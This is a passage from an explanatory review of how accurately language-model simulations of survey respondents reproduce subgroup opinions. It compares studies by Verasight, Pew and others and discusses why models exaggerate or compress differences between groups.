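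More accurate group differences did not make the average coherent. Neumann and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on human ratings of 40 claims. On other claims, the fine-tuned model's gender gaps agreed with the human ones on every topic. But it passed the weak test at only 19 percent of the thresholds they tried, compared with 44 percent for ordinary persona prompts.

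### Errors that vanish from a difference

The overall result can be right when the errors in different subgroups run in opposite directions and cancel out. The gap between two groups can also be right when both are off by the same amount in the same direction, as in the earlier example where both were 20 points off.

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models from four developers answer 60 questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries, then compared their average answers with the World Values Survey and Pew's global surveys. All six models shared 58 percent of the variance in the errors. Of that shared part, 65 percent came from errors that were the same in every country, which cancel out when a researcher compares two countries.

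Models still estimate differences between countries only a little better than they estimate each country's share. Zerhoudi found an average error of 19.9 points for a country's share and 16.6 points for a difference between two countries. The averaged models have 0.58 of the total error variance, made up of about 0.38 that is constant across countries and 0.20 that varies. Taking a difference removes the 0.38 but includes the 0.20 twice, once for each country. The typical error should then fall to √(0.40 / 0.58), or about 0.83, of its size for a single share, which is close to the ratio of Zerhoudi's two averages.

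The shared error also makes it less useful to check several models against one another. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was more than 10 points off. The six models disagreed more on an invalid difference than on a valid one 87 percent of the time, but for single-country shares this fell to 71 percent, because an error common to all the models causes no disagreement. Even among the differences, 63.7 percent of those that the data could classify were invalid, and nearly half could not be classified.

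Zerhoudi confirmed the explanation by estimating the constant error for each answer in seven countries and subtracting it from the results for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. When the error subtracted was one estimated for an unrelated question, the average rose to 24.6 points.

The groups in this study are countries. Bang and colleagues found that a model's errors for a subgroup and for the whole population also tend to go together within a country, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.89. But errors for political parties can go in opposite directions. In the invented electorate, the simulation with overly loyal partisans is 7 points too low for Democrats and 9 points too high for Republicans, so it puts Republicans 98 points above Democrats instead of 82.

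Simulations can also shrink the differences between subgroups. In South Korean exit polls in 2022, support for Yoon Suk-yeol differed by 24.9 points between men and women in their twenties. The best-calibrated simulations in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) gave a gap of 6.0 to 6.8 points. Yet across all age and sex groups, their results had a correlation of 0.92 or more with the exit polls.

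A more accurate estimate of the difference between groups does not guarantee more accurate estimates of the groups themselves, either. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), one procedure missed the French age gap by 0.06 scale points but the group averages by 0.69. Another missed the gap by 0.62 and the averages by 0.31. Both used a DeepSeek model, which gave few valid answers in parts of the first procedure.

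### What a correct overall result supports

A correct total is evidence about the share of the whole population that gives a particular answer. It limits the possible error for a subgroup only if that subgroup makes up more than half the population. If the total is exact, the estimate for a group with 90 percent of the population can be at most about 11 points off, because the estimate for the other 10 percent cannot be more than 100 points off in the other direction.

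Checking both the total and the differences between groups is a much stronger test than checking either alone. Suppose two groups make up the whole population, with shares w and 1 − w, and let a and b be the errors in their estimates. If the total is right, then w·a + (1 − w)·b = 0. If the difference is right, then a = b. Both can hold only if a and b are zero.

An accurate total does not show that simulating people helped. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) compared panels of up to 500 personas with direct estimation, which asks the model for the national percentages up to twenty times and averages its answers. On questions that let people tick several answers, the panels were off by 12.4 points on average and direct estimation by 6.3. Direct estimation was more accurate in all nine comparisons. Panels whose members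 stated a probability for each answer were off by only 5.3 points.

Doudkin, who discloses a commercial interest in simulated panels, then calculated previously unpublished results for three demographic groups. Using the national percentages for every group gave an error of 7.0 points, compared with 7.5 for direct estimation and 7.7 for the better type of panel. In thirty further groups, the panels again did worse than the national figures, though they partly captured which groups were above or below average.

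According to *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), accurate country averages can support an exploratory ranking of countries, but not conclusions about individuals or variation within a country.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends that researchers report accuracy by subgroup and choose the subgroups before looking at the simulated data. For a study of energy tariffs, these might be income bands and housing types. The paper adds that a subgroup with thirty human respondents cannot support a strong conclusion in either direction. On an evenly split question, its margin of error would be ±18 points.

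## How well do recent models reproduce subgroups?

Models have become far more capable since GPT-3, but tests from 2025 and 2026 still find large errors for particular groups. Results differ on which groups models reproduce least accurately, and on whether simulated groups differ from one another too much or too little.

Pew Research Center published a test of digital twins, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, on September 30, 2026. Smith (2026) concluded that the twins estimate the public mood poorly and make especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Republicans are one of the two largest political groups in the country, so a shortage of respondents cannot explain their large errors. Smith also found that the simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew had already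 warned in May 2026 that AI answers understate disagreement in public opinion.

### Errors by race, age and party

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has published a numbered series of tests of simulated surveys since August 2025. It has a commercial interest in how simulated surveys perform, but it publishes its prompts and reports results that favor simulation as well as results that don't.

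In the first test in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) turned the traits of 1,500 American adults from a June 2025 survey into persona prompts and asked several OpenAI models whether each person approved of Donald Trump's performance as president. GPT-4o-mini did best, with an average error of 4 percentage points across the answer options for the whole sample, compared with 23 for the worst model. Its average error for demographic subgroups was 8 points.

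The subgroup errors ran in different directions, so shifting every group by the same amount would not have fixed them. Among Black respondents, 85 percent of the simulated ones disapproved of Trump, compared with 70 percent of the real ones. In the "other race" category, 40 percent of simulated respondents disapproved, compared with 60 percent of real ones. Simulated young people were 8 points too critical of Trump, and simulated people aged 30 to 44 were 10 points too approving.

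A sample of 1,500 adults contains perhaps 180 Black respondents, which gives a margin of error of about ±7 points on a share of 70 percent. The 15-point error is about twice that. The "other race" group is probably smaller, so more of its 20-point error could be due to chance.

Ten months later, Morris and colleagues ran their Census-based pipeline with GPT-5.4 on 16 questions and compared the results with about 15,000 interviews from Verasight's panel. This time the average error was largest for the three party groups, ranging from 10.4 points for independents to 13.8 for Democrats. It was in the high single digits for most race and age groups and between 7.6 and 9.6 points for education groups. Real polls usually have smaller errors for party groups than for racial groups, because they include more Republicans than, for example, Black voters.

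Sampling error in the interviews accounts for little of this. Even if a question appeared in only one of the ten surveys that made up the 15,000 interviews, several hundred independents would have answered it. The sampling error for an evenly split result would then average about 2 points, and subtracting that from 10.4 in quadrature leaves more than 10.

The pipeline pulled both parties towards an even split, but it did not do this to Black voters, young people and college graduates, who also lean strongly Democratic. Some of the pull may come from the political traits that the researchers added to the Census records, because they predicted party, ideology and past vote with a separate statistical model for each. If the predicted traits are less closely correlated than the same traits are in real people, too many simulated Democrats will be conservatives or Trump voters. Democrats as a group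 would then look too moderate even if GPT-5.4 answered perfectly for each person. Morris and colleagues found that the predicted traits missed the real distributions by about 3.6 points on average. They attribute the remaining 3.0 points of the overall error to the language model, although errors from different stages rarely add up exactly.

### Votes are easier than opinions

GPT-5.4's average error of 6.6 points on the overall results covers a wide range of questions:

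| Question | Average error of the overall result |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress in 2026 | 1.8 points |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Making high-skill immigration easier | 4.1 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Pardons for January 6 convictions | 5.4 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Willingness to consider a new party's candidate | 10.1 |
| Trade-off between tax cuts and social spending | 11.0 |
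| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two results are among the strongest published for simulated samples, with errors close to those that sampling alone produces in a real poll. According to Morris and colleagues, party, ideology and past vote, which every persona included, account for more than 95 percent of the variation in both answers. The model has little to work out about a persona who voted for Trump in 2024 and calls himself a conservative Republican, and a table of approval by past vote would probably do nearly as well. The model's answers were among the least accurate on the question about a new party's candidate, which matters more to people who like neither party.

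Morris and Leff (2026) tested a wider range of questions in the fourth Verasight report, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* They gave GPT-5.2 the traits of 2,000 adults and 52 questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers. The average error across 305 answer options was 14.5 points. It was lowest for political questions, at 12.1, and highest for health care questions, at 23.4. The simulation was within 4 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests and on whether capitalism works for the average American. It missed by 30 points on whether people had received inadequate medical care, which is hard to predict from a person's race, age and party.

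Models also do badly on questions about subjects that could not have been in their training data. In the first Verasight test, Morris asked about a proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. Of the real respondents, 28 percent wanted to limit the rules, 43 percent wanted to keep them and 29 percent didn't know. GPT-4o-mini's figures were 59, 41 and 0 percent. The model got the most common answer wrong and left out everyone with no opinion. That omission probably matters most for groups with many politically disengaged members, such as pure independents.

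Newer models have not reliably done better. Two that came out after the first test, o3 and GPT-5, did worse than GPT-4o-mini on the same task. For the second report in the series, Verasight tried GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning, voting records and each person's view on tariffs. Morris and colleagues recall that estimates of the vote for Congress improved while those of Trump's approval got worse. Verasight's *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* reports an error of 11.3 points on immigration.

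Tests on past elections have a further weakness, because a model's training data may include the results. The sixth report, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, avoids this because the researchers froze their forecasts five weeks before Election Day. They used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to simulate 1,000 people in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races, and matched the simulated people to each state's 2024 election result and to current figures on party identification.

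| | Simulated sample | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the two-party margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in the Republicans' favor | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners named correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

An error on the margin is twice the error on one candidate's share, so 8.3 points here corresponds to about 4 points on the scale of the other tests. The polls also overstated Republican support. Removing each method's average error from its total shows how well it told the races apart:

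√(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 for the simulation, and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 for the polls

The polls were better on both measures, but 14 races are too few to say by how much. The simulation's state totals were respectable, given that it used no interviews about these races.

### Simulated groups against simple averages

A researcher who already has a national survey result could use it as the estimate for every group. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found that this was more accurate than asking three leading models to answer for specific groups. The comparison used ten surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, with groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

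A model can fail this test even if it gets the differences between groups right. The simulation in the earlier example got the gap between two groups right but was 20 points too high for both, while giving each group the overall average would have been only 10 points off. The survey average also has the advantage of coming from real answers to the same question. But getting the overall level wrong is probably not the whole explanation, because Ratto found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

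The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group differently on the same question, so one model's accuracy doesn't show how accurate another will be.

Chen and colleagues compared four models with the lookup table of most common answers, which is the equivalent for individuals of the survey average. They used the ten General Social Survey questions and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. On the American questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied with the table at 58.9 percent accuracy when it stated probabilities, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, scored 8 to 9 points lower. A logistic regression trained on the same traits reached 62.2 percent, so the traits contained information that the language models did not use.

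On the World Values Survey, every model was 11 to 22 points less accurate than the table. Long answer scales make exact matches rare, but the models also did worse when Chen and colleagues gave credit for near misses. The models' answers were off by 1.83 to 2.27 scale points on average, compared with 1.74 for the table. The table and the regression had a large advantage because Chen and colleagues built them from thousands of real answers to the same questions. A researcher simulating a new question would have no such data.

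The same models reproduced whole-population results well. When they stated probabilities for each answer, their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real American distributions was only 0.011 to 0.023.

An overall result can look good because individual errors cancel, much as group errors do. In the first Verasight test, GPT-4o-mini turned roughly 20 percent of the people who disapproved of Trump into approvers, and about 20 percent of approvers into disapprovers. With 55 percent disapproving and 42 percent approving, those rates would give the wrong answer for about 19 people in every 100 but change Trump's approval by less than 3 points. (The rates must be approximate, since the simulated approval figure was 3 points too low and these rates would make it too high.)

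### Are the differences between groups too large or too small?

Chen and colleagues found that the four models they tested exaggerated group differences. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation among simulated Americans. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5 percent of the real variation and up to 67 percent of the simulated variation. The models answered as though liberals and conservatives held opposite opinions of banks.

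These are the extreme cases. For the American questions, the median excess was between 3 and 10 percentage points of variation, depending on the model and prompt. It was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for the less capable Llama 3.1 8B. Even an excess of this size matters, because if a trait explains 2 percent of the real variation and 7 percent of the simulated variation, and the total variation is the same, the simulated gaps between groups are almost twice as large as the real ones.

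Part of the median excess may be a matter of sample size, though. The human figures come from the full surveys, while the simulated ones come from only about 100 people per question. In a small sample, some variation lies between groups by chance alone. If a trait has no effect, the expected share is

(k − 1) / (n − 1)

where k is the number of groups and n the number of people. With five groups and 100 people this is 4 percent, which is as large as some of the reported medians. It is far too small to explain a figure of 67 percent.

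The same caution applies to their study of marketing decisions, in which Chen and colleagues asked which group a company would target if it relied on the simulation. The simulated gaps between groups were two to four times the real ones, and the company would have picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 percent of cases. In up to 41 percent of cross-cultural cases, the simulated groups differed by at least 25 points when the real groups differed by at most 10. But five groups of 20 people drawn from the same evenly split population will typically show a gap of about 26 points between the highest and lowest groups. Some of the false splits and wrong targets are therefore probably sampling noise, which simulating more people would reduce.

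*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests whether models invent differences between groups by changing one trait in a persona, keeping the rest the same and comparing the answers. The models reacted to every demographic trait in the prompt, which produced effects that the human data did not support.

*Necessary for What?* (2026) found the opposite error in two US surveys. It varied whose profile a model received and how many traits the profile contained, and found that models made groups look more alike than they are. The models kept the differences in people's circumstances but shrank or even reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto found both errors, with models shrinking group differences on some topics and exaggerating them on others. Ratto also found that models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience, which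 contradicts *Necessary for What?*.

In the Senate test, Verasight found that GPT-6-sol usually got the direction of the differences right but made them too small. Its group estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with those of the CNN Voter Poll. In 2025, Morris had reported a correlation of 0.93 for subgroup opinion, alongside the average error of 8 points. Both correlations are favorable, but they don't measure whether the size of the differences or the overall level is right. If the real gaps for three groups were −20, 0 and 20 points and the simulated ones were −5, 0 and 5, the correlation would still be 1.

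### The tests side by side

| Test | Models | Human benchmark | Overall result | Results for groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, August 2025 | GPT-4o-mini, the best of several | 1,500 US adults | About 4 points off on Trump approval | 8 points off on average; 15 for Black respondents, 20 for "other race" |
| Morris and Leff, January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 2,000 US adults, 52 questions | 14.5 points off; 12.1 on politics | Not the subject of the test |
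| Morris and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | About 15,000 interviews, 16 questions | 6.6 points off | Democrats 13.8, Republicans 11.7, independents 10.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, July 2026 | Two Claude and two Llama models | General Social Survey, World Values Survey | Close when models state probabilities | Traits predict answers too strongly |
| Smith, September 2026 | Digital twins | High-quality Pew polls | Poor | Differences too large; large errors for Republicans and Black adults |
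| *Necessary for What?*, November 2026 | Language models with varying profiles | Two US surveys | Not the subject of the test | Differences in attitudes too small, especially by religion and ethnic origin |
| Verasight, November 2026 | GPT-6-sol | 14 Senate results, CNN Voter Poll | 8.3 points off on the margin | Differences too small; largest errors for the young, pure independents and 2024 non-voters |
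| Ratto, December 2026 | Three leading models | Ten US and Canadian surveys | Not the subject of the test | Less accurate than the survey average; worse for disadvantaged groups |

The error figures are not directly comparable. Error averaged over answer options tends to be smaller for questions with many options, because each option gets a smaller share of responses. Error fell from 14.5 points with GPT-5.2 in January 2026 to 6.6 with GPT-5.4 in June, but the questions and the procedure also changed, so the drop does not measure progress between the two models.

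### Are independents still the worst group?

Pure independents are still among the groups whose votes models simulate worst. In the Senate test, GPT-6-sol erred most on young voters, pure independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These groups tend to lack the information that makes other voters easy to predict. A pure independent has no party to put in the persona, a non-voter has no past vote, and a young adult may have neither. GPT-3 showed the same pattern, with agreement falling as the political content of the backstory got weaker.

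Some of that error may not come from the model. The forecasts were made five weeks before the election, and people without a party are probably more likely than others to decide late. The CNN Voter Poll also has sampling error, which is largest for the smallest groups.

On issue opinions, GPT-5.4's error for independents was the smallest of the three party groups, although it was larger than for most groups defined by race, age or education. The pull towards an even split explains part of this ranking, because it adds little error for a group that is already divided. Suppose a simulation moves every group halfway towards an even split. Democrats who are 90 percent in favor of a policy would appear at 70 percent, an error of 20 points, while independents at 46 percent would appear at 48, an error of 2. But the actual error for independents was 10.4 points, much larger than this pull alone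 would produce.

Those independents are also a different group from the one in the GPT-3 study. The example prompt that Morris and colleagues published asks whether the person is a Democrat, a Republican or an independent, but doesn't ask independents which way they lean. Most of these independents were therefore probably leaners, so the 10.4-point figure is weak evidence about pure independents.

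The wording of a persona can also cause problems. In the 2025 test, the example persona for an independent described someone who would "vote more with the Independent party". A model that takes this literally will simulate supporters of a third party.

Several groups have done worse than independents in at least one test. With GPT-3.5, the average divergence on issue questions was larger for Black respondents than for independents. Pew singled out Republicans and Black adults as less accurately reproduced. Ratto found the lowest accuracy for disadvantaged groups, but did not divide people by party. These results all measure errors in the share of a group giving each answer, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-3's poor result for pure independents, which came from matching individual votes.

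## Why do models turn a mixed group into a single type?

The label "strong Democrat" in a persona prompt gives a model most of the information it needs to predict a person's vote. "Independent, leans to neither party" gives it very little, but the model still has to produce an answer. It can base the answer on the other traits in the persona, answer as a stereotype such as the moderate who avoids taking sides, or spread its answers evenly over the options.

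Suppose that half of a group of independents are slightly liberal and half slightly conservative. Among the liberals, 55 percent favor a policy, 20 percent choose "neither" and 25 percent oppose it. Among the conservatives, 25 percent favor it, 20 percent choose "neither" and 55 percent oppose it.

| Simulated answers | Favor | Neither | Oppose | Total variation distance | Liberals minus conservatives in favor | Individual answers matched |
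|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | 40% | 20% | 40% | n/a | 30 points | n/a |
| Ideology decides every answer | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.20 | 100 points | 55% |
| Everyone is a neutral moderate | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0 points | 20% |
| Even spread for everyone | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.13 | 0 points | 33% on average |

Assigning answers by ideology matches the most individuals but more than triples the gap between liberals and conservatives. Spreading answers evenly comes closest to the group's real distribution, although it uses no information about the members.

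In published simulations, the independents that Sun and colleagues simulated with GPT-3.5 often chose neutral or no-change options, and the Verasight pipeline pulled party groups towards an even split. Researchers have proposed several causes for such errors, but few of their experiments included independents.

### Persona traits count for too much

One proposed cause is that models apply the traits in a persona more consistently than people do. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) tested this with 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries. Each persona listed one respondent's country, nine facts about their life, and their 21 ratings of personal values such as following rules or caring for nature. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as that person.

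The researchers used regressions to predict the real answers and each model's answers from the 31 traits. The traits explained 19 percent of the variance in the real answers. A simulation that drew answers from the true distribution for each persona would also reach about 19 percent. In the simulated answers, the traits explained variation equal to 62 percent of the total human variance for Gemini and 47 percent for GPT-5-mini, or 3.2 and 2.4 times the human figure.

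The models' answers were closer to the typical answer for a profile than to the answer of the real person with that profile. Simulated answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the regression's estimate of how people with the same traits answer on average, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the matching person's real answer. Real people's answers correlated at only 0.44 with the regression's estimate.

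The models also gave the most weight to traits whose meaning is close to the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, the person's rating of equal treatment accounted for 67 percent of what the traits explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 14 percent for real people. Country was the most informative trait for real respondents.

Part of this may come from how the researchers collected the answers. Every prompt asked for exactly one option, and Gemini ran at a temperature of zero. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and at zero the model gives its most likely answer every time. Even a model with perfect probabilities would therefore give the same answer for everyone with the same traits. This does not explain GPT-5-mini's results, because it ran at the default temperature of 1. When Suchecki and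 Florès put the same questions to 1,000 of its personas three times, the answers varied only 12 percent as much as real people's answers do after accounting for the traits. The model might have given a wider spread if asked for percentages, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the test by Chen and colleagues.

Suchecki and Florès also removed the three traits that had most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers to each question, then asked 1,000 personas again. The variation explained by the traits fell by about half. The answers also became more alike, with the share of personas giving the most common answer rising from 45 to 55 percent on average.

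The model made up for the missing traits in different ways, depending on the question. On life satisfaction and loyalty to the country's leaders, it fell back on a stock answer, and the most common response gained more than 22 points. On admitting immigrants of a different ethnic group, it relied on another trait, the person's liking for new experiences, and the remaining traits explained more variation than the full persona had. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers removed only the most influential trait, and the next one on their list became the strongest predictor on 13 of the 15 questions.

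This is the best experimental evidence on how a model behaves when a persona lacks its most predictive trait, and a pure independent's persona is in a similar position on political questions. However, the study did not test independents, since its personas did not mention a party, and it ran the removal test only on GPT-5-mini. Writing "independent" also differs from leaving party out, because the word may itself suggest neutrality, as the equal-treatment rating suggested a view on income differences. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's simulated independents wanted no change to gun rules, which fits this idea. To test it, a researcher could compare answers from the same personas with the party line deleted, marked "not recorded", and filled in with "independent".

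### Does training as an assistant narrow the answers?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Several researchers suspect that this later stage, called instruction tuning or alignment, narrows the range of a model's answers.

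The broadest test comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers to surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other tasks. Its score compares a model's predicted distribution with a guess that splits people evenly over the options:

score = 100 × (1 − model's total variation distance / even guess's total variation distance)

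A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than the even guess scores 0. The researchers divide by the even guess's average distance over a whole dataset, because its distance on a single question is zero when people split evenly.

One study compared the base and tuned versions of 13 models on questions sorted by how much people disagreed. It measured disagreement with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss on the most divided questions.

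On a question with two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. Pure independents' votes for the two main candidates in 2020 split 58 to 42 by YouGov's count, an entropy of 0.98, while a group that votes 97 to 3 has an entropy of 0.19. By this measure, tuning should help a model simulate strong partisans and hurt it on pure independents, though this inference extends a result about questions to groups. The researchers did have models simulate specific groups, but they reported political groups as one category, with scores about 5 points lower than for the general population on the same questions.

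The scoring method may exaggerate how well base models do on divided questions. If a group splits 55 to 45 on a question, and an even guess is off by 0.25 on average across the dataset, a model that answers 50–50 gets 80 points on that question without knowing anything about the group. A base model with flat predictions would therefore score well on such questions. Overall, the best base model scored 15.9, while the best tuned model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

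Hu and colleagues also split the effect of tuning into two parts. Tuned models gained 6.46 points directly, probably because they follow instructions better, and lost 1.74 points because their answers were narrower. This supports the idea that tuning narrows answers, but the estimate assumes that nothing else affects both narrowness and accuracy. The researchers also read the base models' answer probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state percentages, so training was not the only difference between them. This probably hid some of the narrowing, since tuned models did much worse when the researchers read their probabilities the same way.

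Hu and colleagues explain the narrowing by the two directions of the KL divergence. Training a model to predict text penalizes it heavily for giving almost no probability to something that people do write. If people split evenly between two answers and the model gives only one of them, the penalty is infinite. Training on human ratings uses the reverse direction, in which the penalty for the same omission is only ln 2, or about 0.69. The direction doesn't fully explain the narrowing, because both penalties are zero when a model matches its target exactly. Training on ratings also changes the target to favor highly rated answers, and a narrow target would narrow the model's answers in either direction.

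In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) compared base and aligned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral, focusing more on the content of answers than on their spread. Their prompts gave a persona an identity and an attitude toward a group, such as a Republican who dislikes Democrats, and asked for the persona's opinion of that group. About a third of the base models' answers contained something negative, compared with 9 percent of the aligned models'. The base models' opinions matched the attitude in the prompt nearly 80 percent of the time, and the aligned models' about 60 percent. Aligned models did slightly better only when the persona neither liked nor disliked the group.

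The prompts included "independent" as a party label, but the researchers reported results for the three parties together. For party personas, the base and aligned models did about equally well at giving an opinion and at matching the one in the prompt. The experiment therefore gives little reason to blame alignment for blandness in simulated independents.

Lyman and colleagues also repeated the task in which people list four words for each party, with personas based on 1,322 survey respondents. The aligned models' words were more positive and less extreme than the base models'. People used harsher words for Republicans than for Democrats, and this difference largely disappeared in the aligned models' lists. Yet OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judged the lists, identified the writer's party more often from the aligned models' lists than from the base models'. For every model except the smaller Llama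 3, alignment brought GPT-4o's success rate closer to its rate for human lists. Alignment seems to have made the answers milder while tying them more closely to the persona's party.

Assistant training may well have contributed to GPT-3.5's near-unanimous answers, but it is very unlikely to have caused the first reported failure. That failure appeared in *Out of One, Many*, which used a version of GPT-3 that Lyman and colleagues describe as an early base model with little alignment training.

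### Descriptions written by outsiders

A model may also learn about a group mainly from people outside it. Online writers rarely state their own identity, and when they mention an identity, they are often describing someone else. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether this affects simulated answers. They collected written answers from 3,200 people, some answering as themselves and others as they imagined members of another group would. They measured which set of answers the models' answers resembled more.

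The result varied by group and type of question. On questions about what it is like to have a certain identity, four models resembled outsiders' imitations on most measures for White people, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. On political questions, the resemblance held for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, appeared for women and Generation Z as well, and was weaker for White people. The researchers found no such resemblance when the models rated how offensive a message was or rephrased text positively.

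The researchers found flattening, meaning too little variety within a group, much more consistently. All four models gave less varied answers than the real members on nearly every measure. When they sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.4 made its text incoherent before its opinions became as varied as people's.

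One model's developers had removed moralising answers from its training data. That model also flattened groups, so training against harmful answers cannot be the only cause. But it was still a tuned model, so the result does not show that base models flatten groups as much.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the standard training objective, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text, but Hu and colleagues say the same objective encourages a model to cover the whole range of human answers. The mathematics supports Hu and colleagues. The objective, log-loss, is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, so it doesn't reward a model for dropping the less common answers. A model can still describe a group too uniformly if the text it learned from does.

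This is a possible but untested explanation for how models simulate independents, since much political writing about them comes from commentators who portray them as moderate swing voters. None of the 16 identities in the study was a political party. A test would need answers from independents as themselves and from partisans imitating them. The study's four models also date from 2023.

### Too little variation between simulated people

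In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the traits of 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 ANES and asked it to rate parties and social groups on a feeling thermometer. They generated 30 simulated people for each real one. The simulated ratings had overall averages fairly close to the real ones but varied much less.

The lack of variation can lead a researcher who uses simulated data to plan a study to survey far too few people. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a survey would need to detect that the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one had grown since 2012. They estimated 33 from the simulated data and about 300 from the spread and the change in the real data.

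Their simulated partisans were also too extreme. Average ratings for party groups were off by 10 to 20 points on the 100-point scale, and simulated Democrats were warmer towards liberals and colder towards conservatives than real Democrats are. The personas included independents but did not specify which way they leaned, and the discussion of these errors is about Democrats and Republicans.

Several causes could produce a small spread in a model's answers, and a persona's traits can shape the answers too strongly even when the spread isn't small. In the study by Suchecki and Florès, the persona determined Gemini's answers too strongly, yet those answers kept 87 percent of the human variance and varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions.

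### Exaggerated or compressed?

Some studies report that models exaggerate group differences, as Pew did with digital twins, while others report that models shrink them, as Verasight did in the Senate test. The results from Bisbee and colleagues suggest that these reports differ partly because the studies measure different things.

Suppose two groups of equal size rate a party 60 and 40 on average, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 30. The variance between groups is 10² = 100 and the variance within them is 30² = 900, so group membership explains 100 / 1,000, or 10 percent, of the variation. Now suppose a simulation gives averages of 57 and 43 with a standard deviation of 15. The variance between groups is 49 and the variance within them is 225, so group membership explains 18 percent. The simulation shrinks the gap from 20 points to 14 but almost doubles the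 share of variation that group membership explains. Researchers could therefore describe the same simulation as compressing group differences if they compared gaps, or as exaggerating them if they compared shares of variation.

This could explain some of the excess that Chen and colleagues found, since they measured shares of variation, but not all of it, because the gaps themselves were also too large in their marketing study.

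The question also matters a great deal. Suchecki and Florès calculated how strongly predictable differences among real people appeared in the models' answers. A slope of 1 means the differences are the right size, a higher slope means the model exaggerates them, and a lower slope means it shrinks them.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted | 2.01 | 1.09 |
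| Satisfaction with life | 1.55 | 1.14 |
| Children should learn obedience | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| Most people try to be fair | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Admitting immigrants of a different ethnic group | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Interest in politics | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The personas and the prompt format were the same throughout, so the variation within each column comes from the questions. Both models exaggerated differences on obedience, where the persona included a rating of how much the person values following rules. Both nearly erased differences in political interest, because Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80 percent of personas and GPT-5-mini did so for 89 percent, compared with 33 percent of real people. The model also matters, since Gemini exaggerated differences on fairness and GPT-5-mini shrank them.

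Averaged over all 15 questions, the slopes were close to the right size (1.15 for Gemini and 0.91 for GPT-5-mini), even though the traits explained two to three times too much variation. Both can be true because, going by the published figures, only about half of that variation follows the differences that the regression found among real people. Most of the rest is differences between personas that the regression did not find among real people with the same traits.

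The way answers are elicited from the model probably contributes as well. Counting one pick per simulated person tends to push a group towards its majority answer, as in the near-unanimous votes that Sun and colleagues obtained. The Verasight pipeline asked each simulated person for a probability on every option, and its party groups came out too evenly divided. These two studies also used different models, questions and personas, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the method. The clearest evidence from within a single study comes from Hu and colleagues, who found that stated percentages were more accurate than answer probabilities for every tuned model they compared. That result concerns accuracy rather than the size of group differences.

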